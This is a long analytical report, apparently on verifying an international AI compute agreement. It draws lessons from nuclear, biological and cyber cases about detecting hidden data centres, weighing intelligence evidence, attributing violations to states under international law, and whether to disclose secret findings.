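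Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant in 1978, and only about a dozen people knew about the whole project. British assessments of 1979 and 1980 correctly found no intention to build a bomb but didn't mention the plant. Argentina's president announced it in November 1983. West Germany had supplied Argentina's first power reactor and exchanged staff with its nuclear agency, yet a West German assessment in 1985 still left the plant out. According to a CIA paper of that year, American intelligence had known about the plant since 1981, although earlier American assessments don't mention it either. A former Argentine official said that the American embassy's nuclear attaché asked to see the site after satellites photographed it, and the Argentines disguised everything for the visit. This may explain the omission, since the attaché left without learning what the building was for, even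 if the satellites had found the right one.

Political scientist Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* counts ten states that tried to build a nuclear weapon in secret, of which only South Africa succeeded, according to a 2024 NDU Press review. Detection can't be credited with all nine failures, because some of those states gave up for their own reasons or stopped under pressure from an ally. The Americans suspected South Africa for years but had little concrete information, partly because they watched the southern hemisphere less closely, as Narang explained in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Satellites found a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977. South Africa abandoned the site but built six bombs elsewhere, which it dismantled before announcing them in 1993.

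No source here gives a proper statistical distribution of detection delays, but the dates of the best-known cases give a rough idea of how long it took from the start of the secret work until outsiders could be sure of it.

| Programme | Secret work began | Outsiders could be sure | Delay | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African bombs | 1974 | 1993 | 19 years | The president's announcement |
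| Soviet biological weapons after the ban | 1972 | 1989 | 17 years | A defector |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1985 | 2002–03 | 17–18 years | Exiles, satellite images and inspectors |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector and inspectors, after a war |
| Argentine enrichment plant | 1978 | 1981 or 1983 | 3–5 years | Possibly satellites, then an announcement |

These cases are well known partly because they went badly, so the typical delay is probably shorter. In several, suspicion came much earlier than certainty. South Africa's programme came under suspicion only three years after it started. But satellites alone didn't settle any of the five cases, unless the CIA's claim about Argentina is right.

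Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for large and complex programmes and, surprisingly, for those that imported much of their technology. They were more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspection rules. Bollfrass thinks inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they only check the accounts at open sites. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because a government with something to hide is less likely to accept strict inspections.

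Agencies can be good at judging how far a country's programme has progressed but bad at finding its secret buildings. The Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* reports on a three-year study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The study concluded that American abilities to find undeclared nuclear facilities were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". For hidden compute, the ability to find secret buildings matters more than the ability to judge progress.

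### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record is less useful as a guide to AI because a hidden AI project mostly doesn't have to go through the same slow and conspicuous steps as a bomb programme. A state that wants enriched uranium usually has to build a plant to make it, and agencies look for that plant. The closest equivalent in AI is a factory for advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build one covertly today, because the factories are too large and complex. But a state doesn't need its own factory when millions of finished chips are already in circulation. Searching for a hidden AI project is therefore more like looking for stolen uranium than looking for the enrichment plant at Natanz, and Bollfrass's finding about imports suggests that agencies may be overconfident about tracing purchases.

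Koopmanschap and Barten also see an advantage over nuclear inspection. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, agencies would need to search only for chips that parties had hidden before it began. Nuclear inspectors also have to look for material produced after an agreement begins, since a country can always mine more uranium.

Time is the bigger problem. Iraq worked on enrichment for nine years without getting a bomb, so even a very late discovery came soon enough. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed even Aguirre's high ceiling of 10^27 operations in about ten months, as calculated earlier, and every delay in the table is longer than that. Agencies would have more time than this comparison suggests, because they could also look for the cluster while its owner collected chips, wired a building and hired staff, which might take a year or two. But a state could do much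 of that before signing, when it had no duty to declare anything.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces that can correct a mistake. At the end of the Second World War, American agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Within days, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test, and the dust showed Washington that its estimate was wrong. In 2003 Iran refurbished a workshop before letting inspectors take samples, which still contained particles of enriched uranium. A training run's traces are mostly digital, and the owner can delete them or move the finished model to a few disks.

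Biological weapons are the closer parallel in one important way: legal and illegal work can look the same. Biopreparat's factories made real medicines, and an aerial photograph of a fermentation tank doesn't show what is growing in it. Similarly, a company might use the same chips for a permitted model in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon. The Biological Weapons Convention bans certain purposes and has no inspection system, so outsiders had to prove what the Soviet laboratories were for. An AI agreement could partly avoid this difficulty by requiring parties to declare every cluster above a certain size, since an undeclared one would then break the rules whatever it was computing. The ambiguity would remain at declared sites and for clusters just below the limit.

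Scher concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Baker argues in an earlier study that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. They are mostly discussing different tasks, as Baker considers training on thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can examine, while Scher asks how anyone would find a small covert project. History supports both fairly well, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, but secret sites have often gone unnoticed for years.

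Insiders settled the Soviet case and began to reveal the Iraqi programme after satellites had left analysts unsure, but an insider's lies caused much of the error in 2003. The most transferable lesson is that an agency checking a compute agreement would want sources inside AI projects and the chance to question them itself, instead of relying on another service's summaries.

Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain completely unknown. States usually want others to know they have the bomb, because it can't deter anyone if it is secret, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. The first reason is much weaker for AI. A government that had secretly trained a powerful model could use it for research, hacking or planning without telling anyone, and might benefit most while its rivals believed it was keeping its promise.

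## How sure can an agency be that a site is a violation, and whose violation it is?

Innocent buildings vastly outnumber hidden data centres, so most of the buildings an agency flags as suspicious will turn out to be innocent, even if its test is good.

### An illustration with 1,000 sites

Suppose there are 1,000 large sites, and exactly one of them is hidden compute. The numbers in this example are invented, though 1,000 is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for data centres above 10 megawatts. An agency has a test, perhaps a program that scores satellite images, which flags 90% of violators but also 5% of innocent sites.

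If the agency tests all 1,000 sites, it will flag 0.9 violators on average, plus 5% of the 999 innocent sites, or about 50. The chance that a flagged site is the violator is therefore:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95) = 1.8%

The agency then checks the flagged sites with a different test. If this test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the earlier ones, it will clear 95% of the remaining innocent sites. Another such test will clear 95% of the innocent sites still flagged.

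| Independent flags | Violators still under suspicion (average) | Innocent sites still under suspicion (average) | Chance that a flagged site is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 0.9 | 49.95 | 1.8% |
| Two | 0.81 | 2.50 | 24% |
| Three | 0.729 | 0.125 | 85% |

Each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 18, because the test is 18 times as likely to flag a violator as an innocent site (90% ÷ 5%). The odds start at 1 to 999, and three flags raise them to nearly 6 to 1.

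An agency that waits for three flags can be more certain, but it will miss the real violator 27% of the time. It could also still make a false accusation. Even if none of the 1,000 sites contained hidden compute, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of them got three flags.

The starting odds matter as much as the quality of the test. Suppose shipping records had already shown that a missing batch of chips went to one of 20 buildings. One flag would then make a building 49% likely to be the right one, and two would make it 94% likely.

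### When several reports are really one

The calculation works only if the tests' errors are independent. If a second report just repeats the first, it is equally likely to arrive whether or not the site is a violation, so the probability stays at 1.8% however many times the report is repeated. For example, the hundred or so German reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories before the 2003 war came from one man.

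Partial overlap between the tests' errors weakens the evidence nearly as much as full overlap. Suppose each additional test also flags half of the innocent sites that the earlier tests flagged. Two flags then give a 3.1% probability of a violation, compared with 24% if the errors were independent, and three flags give 5.5%, compared with 85%.

Evidence from different sources is likely to overlap when an agency is looking for hidden data centres. A bitcoin mine might look suspicious in a satellite photograph, a thermal image and an electricity record. An agency might count these as three sources, but they all show the same thing, that the building uses a lot of electricity, and that is not in question. A technician's report or a customs record would add much more, because the heat from a bitcoin mine would not make either one point to an AI cluster.

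The same problem arises when a site really is a violation. A state that disguises a data centre as a cold store may fool both the photograph and the thermal image, so the chance of missing it is higher than the 90% figures imply.

Human sources can overlap without anyone realising it. Two allied services may be paying the same agent, or one may pass on the other's report without naming its origin. The remedy is to trace each report to the person or device that produced it, but services dislike sharing that information, even with allies.

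### How agencies express doubt

American analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The rules fix what words of probability mean:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
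| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the illustration, a site with one flag has "almost no chance" of being the violator, a site with two is "unlikely" to be, and a site with three is "very likely" to be. "Unlikely" may mislead here, because the two-flag site's 24% chance of being a secret AI cluster is 240 times that of a site picked at random.

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, while probability describes how likely the event is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. A report that follows this rule might read: "The building very likely contains undeclared chips. Our confidence is low, because this judgement depends on one source whose access we can't confirm."

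The rules also require analysts to describe their sources' access, motives and possible bias, and to separate information from assumptions. Analysts should also consider other explanations and state what evidence would change their minds. A common assumption about a suspected data centre would be that the missing servers are in the building that looks most suitable. If that is wrong, the rest of the analysis may be about a warehouse that has nothing to do with a violation.

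The January 2017 assessment by American agencies of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election defined its confidence levels. Moderate confidence generally meant that the information was credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher level. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin's government had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency, which worked on the same assessment, had only moderate confidence. A research paper that ODNI (2024) released argues for refining or replacing confidence levels. They are supposed to express certainty in standard terms, but the 2017 split shows that agencies can apply them differently.

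### Who can act on moderate confidence?

A policymaker has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of doing nothing. If *W* is the cost of acting against an innocent party and *M* the cost of ignoring a real violation, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is higher than:

*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If ignoring a violation would be four times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold for acting is 20%, and two flags in the illustration would be enough. If the action is only redirecting a satellite, *W* is tiny, and a single flag may justify it. So a leader can reasonably act on moderate confidence, especially when the action is private and reversible.

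A treaty body can't so easily act on a judgment made with moderate confidence. A public finding of violation may justify sanctions, and the members who vote on it usually can't see the evidence. The accused state's allies would point out that moderate confidence, by definition, means the evidence lacks strong corroboration. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, also demands strong evidence, and said in 2007 that it must be "fully conclusive" for exceptionally grave charges.

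Parties could let their treaty body act on weaker evidence if its early responses were mild. Baker and colleagues suggest steps for handling ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts that handles misunderstandings. It could then investigate the suspicious organisation more intensively and ask the accused state for more access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while the inquiry continues. A shutdown would be expensive, and it would work only on clusters the verifier knows about.

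They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't split a large violation into small, doubtful ones. Partial penalties could be fair on average but would still sometimes punish an innocent party, which the other members might find harder to accept than a request for an explanation.

Other countries can trust a government's report that its rival is complying more easily than its accusation that the rival is cheating. Baker and colleagues note that a country with weak intelligence services might rely on the United States to check China, and on China to check the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. If the United States has searched hard and makes no complaint, other countries can be somewhat reassured, but if it does complain, they'll wonder whether it has another motive.

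Finding no violating site is more reassuring if the search was likely to find one. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has such a site. If it searches with methods that would find the site 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. If its methods would find the site only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%.

### Four questions about a suspicious site

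Attribution means establishing who owns and runs a site and who ordered the activity there. An agency assessing a data centre also needs to know what the chips are computing.

| Question | Best sources | Why the answer may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Sales records, company registers, bank transfers | The registered owner may be a front |
| Who operates the site? | Staff, contractors, power and building contracts | The operator may rent the machines to someone else |
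| Who ordered it? | Intercepted messages, a source among officials or executives | A company may have acted without the government's approval |
| What does it compute? | Training code and logs, obtained by hacking or from an insider | The work can change within minutes, and the operator can fake or delete the logs |

The country where the chips are located may not be the country of the company using them. According to IFP, the White House has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A satellite image would show a data centre in Thailand, and the chip maker's sales records would probably list the cloud company or its supplier. An agency would need the cloud company's customer records, or a source who had seen them, to learn that the user was Chinese.

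Ownership is usually the easiest question to answer, because chips are expensive and somebody has to pay for them. But records may show only that something is missing, as with Megaspeed's unexplained chips, and not who the new owner is.

Identifying the operator requires information from closer to the site. Clues include who holds the electricity contract, who employs the guards and who replaces failed servers, and a recruited technician could confirm them. Finding out who ordered the project requires access to private discussions within a government or company, which an agency may never get even if it knows the building's exact address.

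The hardest question is what the chips are computing, because a building looks the same from outside whatever they are doing. Even a trusted meter on the machine's power supply wouldn't settle it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy each operation needs depends on things the operator controls, such as the precision of the numbers. The same electricity reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that use less.

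Researchers tested how much computing a cheating operator could hide from a meter on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming nobody could tamper with the meter. The operator could hide computing equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster, less precise format than the declared work. Extra restrictions on the operator, such as repeating the declared work under known conditions, reduced the figure to 5.9%. An agency watching from abroad would have neither the meter nor the restrictions.

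An accusation that depends on all four answers is less certain than any one of them. If an agency is 90% sure of each and the errors are independent, it is only 66% sure that all four are right. If an agreement required parties to declare every large cluster, the agency would not need to find out what an undeclared one computes. The legal rules on responsibility determine whether the agency also has to know who gave the order.

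### When a state answers for a private company

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in a set of articles. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat several of them as binding custom.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a state organ runs the site, which includes any ministry, military unit, court or local government. If a provincial science department ran a hidden cluster, the state would be responsible even if the national government knew nothing about it. The state would also be responsible if an official broke instructions while acting in an official capacity.

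States normally aren't responsible for what private companies do. One exception is companies that the law empowers to exercise government authority. In an example from the commentary in a United Nations compilation, a state is responsible for how a railway company uses its police powers but not for how the company sells tickets. Training an AI model would usually be more like selling tickets, so this exception wouldn't cover it.

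The other main exception is a company that acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the particular act that broke the rules. In a 1986 case, Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for the conduct of the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels but not for their abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses were committed.

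In 1999 an international criminal tribunal applied a looser test, "overall control", to Bosnian Serb forces that Yugoslavia supported. The tribunal was deciding whether the conflict was international, which the International Law Commission considered a different legal question from state responsibility. The International Court of Justice kept the stricter test in 2007.

A state isn't automatically responsible for the actions of a company it owns. It becomes responsible if it uses its ownership to achieve a particular result, and courts may disregard the separate legal status of a company that exists to commit fraud. So if a state-owned cloud company built an undeclared cluster, an agency would need evidence that officials had directed the project, such as an intercepted order or minutes of a meeting. State shareholdings and cheap loans would raise suspicion but wouldn't be enough. The state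 would also become responsible if it acknowledged the project as its own and adopted it, for example by publicly taking over the cluster to keep using it.

An agreement could avoid most of this by making each state responsible for preventing violations on its territory. The breach would then be the state's failure to stop the cluster, whoever ordered it. Under the Commission's articles, such a breach begins when the event occurs and lasts as long as the event does, so a government couldn't dismiss an active cluster as a past mistake.

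The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a strong precedent because it makes states responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. If a company launches a satellite illegally, nobody has to prove that its government told it to.

Lawyers usually read a duty to prevent something as a duty to make reasonable efforts, so the accuser would have to show that the government knew about the cluster or should have known. A strict duty would remove the need to show this, but governments would be reluctant to accept it if the limit were very low. In a large country, some company would probably exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty by mistake.

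A court can sometimes infer what a government knew. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had given no warning. A court could similarly infer that a state knew about a 100-megawatt data centre on its own grid, but not about a container of 100 chips behind a shop.

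A duty limited to a state's own territory would still miss a company that rents computing abroad, as Moonshot reportedly did in Thailand. Parties would also need to cover their own companies' overseas activities or get the host country to join.

### What persuades other states: the record of cyber attacks

Governments have publicly accused each other of hacking for more than a decade, and the evidence is much like what an agency might have on hidden compute. Attackers use other people's machines, private groups often work with governments, and the accused state nearly always denies the accusation.

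In November 2014 hackers stole files from Sony Pictures and wiped many of its computers, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities with earlier North Korean malware and overlapping internet addresses. The FBI said it couldn't reveal everything without exposing its sources. North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation. Several independent security experts doubted the FBI's account because criminals can copy code and use the same servers, and some suspected a former employee.

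President Obama's government imposed sanctions two weeks after the accusation, without convincing the sceptics. The FBI's director then said that the hackers had sometimes failed to disguise their connections, exposing internet addresses that only North Korea used. The government didn't publish its full case until 2018, almost four years after the attack, when the Justice Department released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer. The complaint linked the Sony attack to others through email accounts, shared code and reused equipment. Outsiders could check this reasoning for mistakes, which they couldn't do with a short statement that the FBI was sure.

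Technical similarities can mislead investigators because they can be forged. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some early analysis pointed to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky found that the attackers had forged the part of the file that records which programming tools its makers used, so that it matched North Korean malware. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Analysts who had counted each resemblance to North Korean code as a separate clue would have included evidence the attackers had planted. A state could similarly leave another country's shipping labels in a data centre it wanted to disown.

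Physical evidence is often easier for outsiders to judge than malware. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the world's chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague. In October the Dutch government went public and showed the equipment, the passports and a receipt for a taxi ride from near a Russian military intelligence building to a Moscow airport. Russia still denied wrongdoing.

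Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in a 2015 UN report that states should substantiate accusations that another state carried out a cyberattack. They also agreed that tracing an attack to a country's territory or networks may not be enough by itself to show that its government was responsible. Similarly, finding a hidden compute site in a country may not be enough to show that its government ordered it.

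In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. They set up no inspectors, so intelligence agencies and security companies did the checking. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was breaking the agreement, and Beijing denied it. Proving a violation required showing both who the hackers were and why they had taken the files.

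## Why are secret findings hard to turn into evidence others can act on?

An agency can be certain that it has found a violation and still fail to convince other governments. Suppose a technician secretly tells an American agency that a Chinese warehouse holds 8,000 undeclared H100s, and sends photographs. If the United States publishes the photographs, other governments may believe it, but Chinese investigators can work out who had access to the room and arrest the technician. Publishing only the conclusion would protect the technician, but other governments would have to trust the United States without seeing the evidence.

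In the same week of June 2019, American officials made one intelligence finding public without evidence and another with it. The Defense Intelligence Agency asserted that Russia had carried out nuclear tests with a nuclear yield, but gave no details. Russia's foreign ministry called this "absolutely groundless". The US military also released raw surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from the side of an oil tanker. Even some allies doubted this evidence, because the pictures were ambiguous and nothing else supported them. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson described both episodes in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, published by Good Authority.

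### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book they were drafting in 2018. It arises when a state knows something that would help enforce an international rule, but would let others change their behaviour harmfully if it became widely known. They call the gain from disclosure the "incrimination benefit", because other states can see the violation and press the violator to stop, and they call the harm the "adaptation cost". A target who learns of a phone tap stops using the phone, a target who sees a satellite picture moves or covers the site, and an exposed human source may be imprisoned or killed.

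Deciding whether to disclose a secret finding is easy when disclosure would bring no benefit or do no harm. A state with evidence against a friend usually keeps quiet because it doesn't want the friend punished. A state can publish freely if the target already knows how the other side is watching, or if the target can't adapt, for instance because it can't afford to move its programme underground.

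American governments have sometimes kept such findings secret and sometimes published them. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but still said nothing. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy's government published U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which convinced almost everybody. But a CIA memo of March 1963 said that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

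Governments often publish a finding without its sensitive details, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, partly because the details are often what make the finding useful. An inspector who hears only that there is a hidden cluster somewhere in western China has nothing to check. The accuser also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so outsiders suspect manipulation when it won't show its evidence. They can point to Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the Security Council on Iraqi weapons as a reason for suspicion.

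A government can instead show the raw intelligence to a few trusted allies, but those allies may not be the ones it needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson imagine an American government that trusts Britain and Australia with its secrets but needs Ghana's and Estonia's votes on the IAEA board.

One proposed solution is for a state to give its secret evidence to an international organisation, where a few vetted staff store it securely. The staff compare it with other information and, if the organisation has inspectors, follow it up. The organisation then publishes its conclusions without revealing the secrets. This works only if the accusing state believes the organisation can keep a secret and the other members believe its staff are competent and neutral.

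Practitioners told Carnegie and Carson that leaks of such material were rare. One admitted that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but the system was still useful because it kept everybody else out. It would offer little protection in a compute agreement between the United States and China, because the governments most able to break in would be the ones the secrets were about.

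### Does a better vault produce more sharing?

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the IAEA, which began to handle its members' intelligence more systematically after the 1991 Gulf War. They compiled new data on the intelligence that states had given the agency, analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation, and compared the years before and after the agency improved its protection of secrets. They published the argument in an article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019). *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), a chapter of their book, reports that once the IAEA could protect intelligence better, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

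The first result is more convincing. Researchers can count only the sharing that has come to light, and governments release their recent files last, so the data probably miss more of the sharing in recent years than in earlier ones. The real increase may therefore be larger than the measured one. The drop in suspected facilities has too many other possible causes. In the same decade, the Soviet Union collapsed, several governments gave up nuclear ambitions, and IAEA inspectors began taking environmental samples and gained wider access. The end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson argue made the IAEA's reforms possible, could have reduced the number of secret facilities even without the vault.

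Even if a body verifying a compute agreement could keep intelligence perfectly secure, states would share selectively, and outsiders couldn't tell what they held back. It might receive plenty of American intelligence about China and plenty of Chinese intelligence about the United States, but very little from either country about its own partners.

Governments may also keep quiet about a violation even when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it, which gives them more reason to cheat. A government that wants an agreement to survive might therefore prefer to deal with a small violation privately.

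Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers it risky but indispensable for national agencies to share intelligence with international inspectors. Agencies are flexible and good at picking up the first signs of secret activity, but few governments would let a rival's spies into their buildings. Though inspectors can't search a whole country, they have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Arms control agreements generally allow agencies to pass intelligence to inspectors. The practice is controversial because an agency may lose a source, and inspectors may lose their reputation for neutrality if they act on a bad lead. Acton thought that sharing had still become more common, especially during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, and wanted governments to make it routine.

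Acton's conclusion holds only if inspectors have no other way to find hidden sites. An article from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, suggests giving the IAEA its own intelligence capability. Carnegie and Carson explain that states rarely allow this because they see spying as a core part of their sovereignty, worry that an international spy service would turn on them, and don't want to pay for it. A similar service for AI would need approval from the governments it would watch.

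### An illustration: publish, tip off or keep quiet?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's human source has revealed a hidden cluster. The agency's government would value action by other states at 100, but the source is worth 120 because the source could keep reporting for years.

- If the government publishes everything, the chance of action rises by 0.4, but there is a 0.5 chance of losing the source.
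- If it gives inspectors a confidential tip-off, the chance of action rises by only 0.3, but the chance of losing the source is 0.1.

Net value = rise in chance of action × value of action − chance of losing the source × value of the source

Publishing: 0.4 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −20

Tip-off: 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 120 = +18

Keeping quiet is worth 0, so publishing is worse than doing nothing and the tip-off is best. The answer changes with the value of the source:

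| Value of the source | Publish | Tip off | Keep quiet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +30 | +28 | 0 | Publish |
| 120 | −20 | +18 | 0 | Tip off |
| 400 | −160 | −10 | 0 | Keep quiet |

Publishing is best if the source is worth less than 25, the tip-off is best if it is worth between 25 and 300, and keeping quiet is best if it is worth more than 300. If the source is worth 120, publishing is better than the tip-off only when action is worth more than 480, as it might be if the hidden cluster were about to finish training a very dangerous model.

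The probabilities of exposing the source matter just as much. A defector who has already left the country is no longer at risk, so publishing is worth 40 and the tip-off 30. Governments can therefore be much more open about defectors than about agents still in place. But if only six people know where a cluster is, the security service will know which six to question when an inspector arrives. Once the tip-off's chance of exposing the source passes 0.25, keeping quiet is better.

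Delay also weakens the case for a tip-off. If inspectors take so long that action is worth only 50, the tip-off is worth +3. The 0.3 rise in the chance of action also assumes inspectors with a right to visit, and no such body exists for AI compute. Without one, a tip-off might raise the chance of action by less than 0.12, and then it isn't worth the risk.

The calculation treats the options as alternatives, but a government can tip off inspectors first and publish later if the suspected state keeps them out. Three nuclear cases show how order and timing worked in practice.

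### Fordow, 2009

By 2009 American, British and French intelligence had been watching a tunnel site near the Iranian city of Qom for several years. Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant there, now known as Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials later said they had waited to go public until the site could hardly be anything but an enrichment plant, because Iran could otherwise have said that the tunnels were for something else.

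On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. American officials believed Iran had discovered that the plant was no longer secret. They briefed the IAEA, and on 25 September Barack Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy announced the plant at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh.

Inspectors reached the site a month later and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with no centrifuges in it. Iran said it had decided in 2007 to build there, but commercial satellite images bought by the IAEA showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. On 27 November the IAEA's board voted 25 to 3 to urge Iran to stop building, with Russia and China in favour. The three Western governments won that vote without publishing how they knew about the plant, because Iran had admitted that it existed and the inspectors could see the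 rest for themselves.

The public announcement of Fordow may have led to a source's death. Iran arrested Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister with British citizenship, in 2019 and executed him in January 2023 as a British spy. *The New York Times* reported that year that he had told Britain about Fordow. Britain hasn't confirmed this, and the ten years between the announcement and the arrest make it hard to tell whether one led to the other.

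Waiting until a building's purpose is undeniable would be more dangerous with AI than with nuclear enrichment. Fordow was still empty when the world heard about it, but a data centre may look like a warehouse until workers install the cooling equipment, and by then training may be only weeks away.

### Syria, 2007 to 2011

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel didn't officially admit it until 2018. Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building on the spot.

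The United States gave no details for more than seven months. Then, on 24 April 2008, intelligence officials briefed Congress and journalists and released a video comparing photographs taken inside the building during construction with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The officials said they had kept quiet for fear that publicity would push Syria to retaliate, so protecting sources was not their only reason. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

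The photographs were as direct as such evidence gets, but Syria denied everything. ElBaradei, still the head of the IAEA, complained that nobody had told the agency before the bombing, when inspectors could have examined the site. They visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles and refused further visits. On 24 May 2011, more than three years after the video, the IAEA reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to refer Syria to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

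Tipping off inspectors before Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007 might have produced better evidence within weeks, but it would also have warned Syria. Syria could then have hidden equipment or started the reactor, and bombing a running reactor would have risked spreading radioactive material. Israel and the United States valued surprise more than proof. The owner of an AI cluster could load the servers onto trucks and clear the site much faster than Syria cleared its reactor, so inspectors who received the evidence seven months late would probably find an empty hall with a large power supply.

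### The documents Iran could not keep

In 2004 American intelligence obtained a large collection of electronic documents about Iran, reportedly from a laptop. The documents described tests of high explosives, a project to convert uranium, and a redesigned missile nose cone that seemed meant for a nuclear warhead. The United States began showing the material to the IAEA in 2005 but controlled who else could see it.

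The IAEA then had to ask Iran to explain documents the agency couldn't hand over. In May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and didn't have permission to give Iran copies. Iran looked at what the inspectors could show, called it a forgery and pointed out that the papers lacked the proper official markings. It sent a 117-page reply and also conceded that some details were accurate, but said they concerned civilian or conventional military work. ElBaradei repeatedly asked the countries that had supplied the documents to let him share more.

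The inspectors made progress mainly by collecting other evidence. In November 2011 the IAEA said it held more than a thousand pages of documents, along with information from more than ten countries and from its own work, and judged the information "overall, credible". It issued its final assessment in December 2015, ten years after it first saw the documents. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued until 2009, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills.

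The restrictions gave Iran a good argument that other governments could repeat without defending its nuclear work, though Iran would probably have denied the allegations whatever it had been given. They also meant that states with no intelligence of their own had to trust the IAEA's judgement of documents they had never seen. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing the IAEA's system of checks without explaining the changes to outsiders or even to the agency's member states. An agency that holds secret intelligence needs its members' trust, which is harder to keep when they don't know how its staff use that intelligence.

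### What American officials said about DeepSeek's chips

The closest thing to such a dispute over AI compute concerns the Chinese model developer DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips despite US export controls. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that the official said the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, but declined to say whether it had succeeded or to describe the shell companies.

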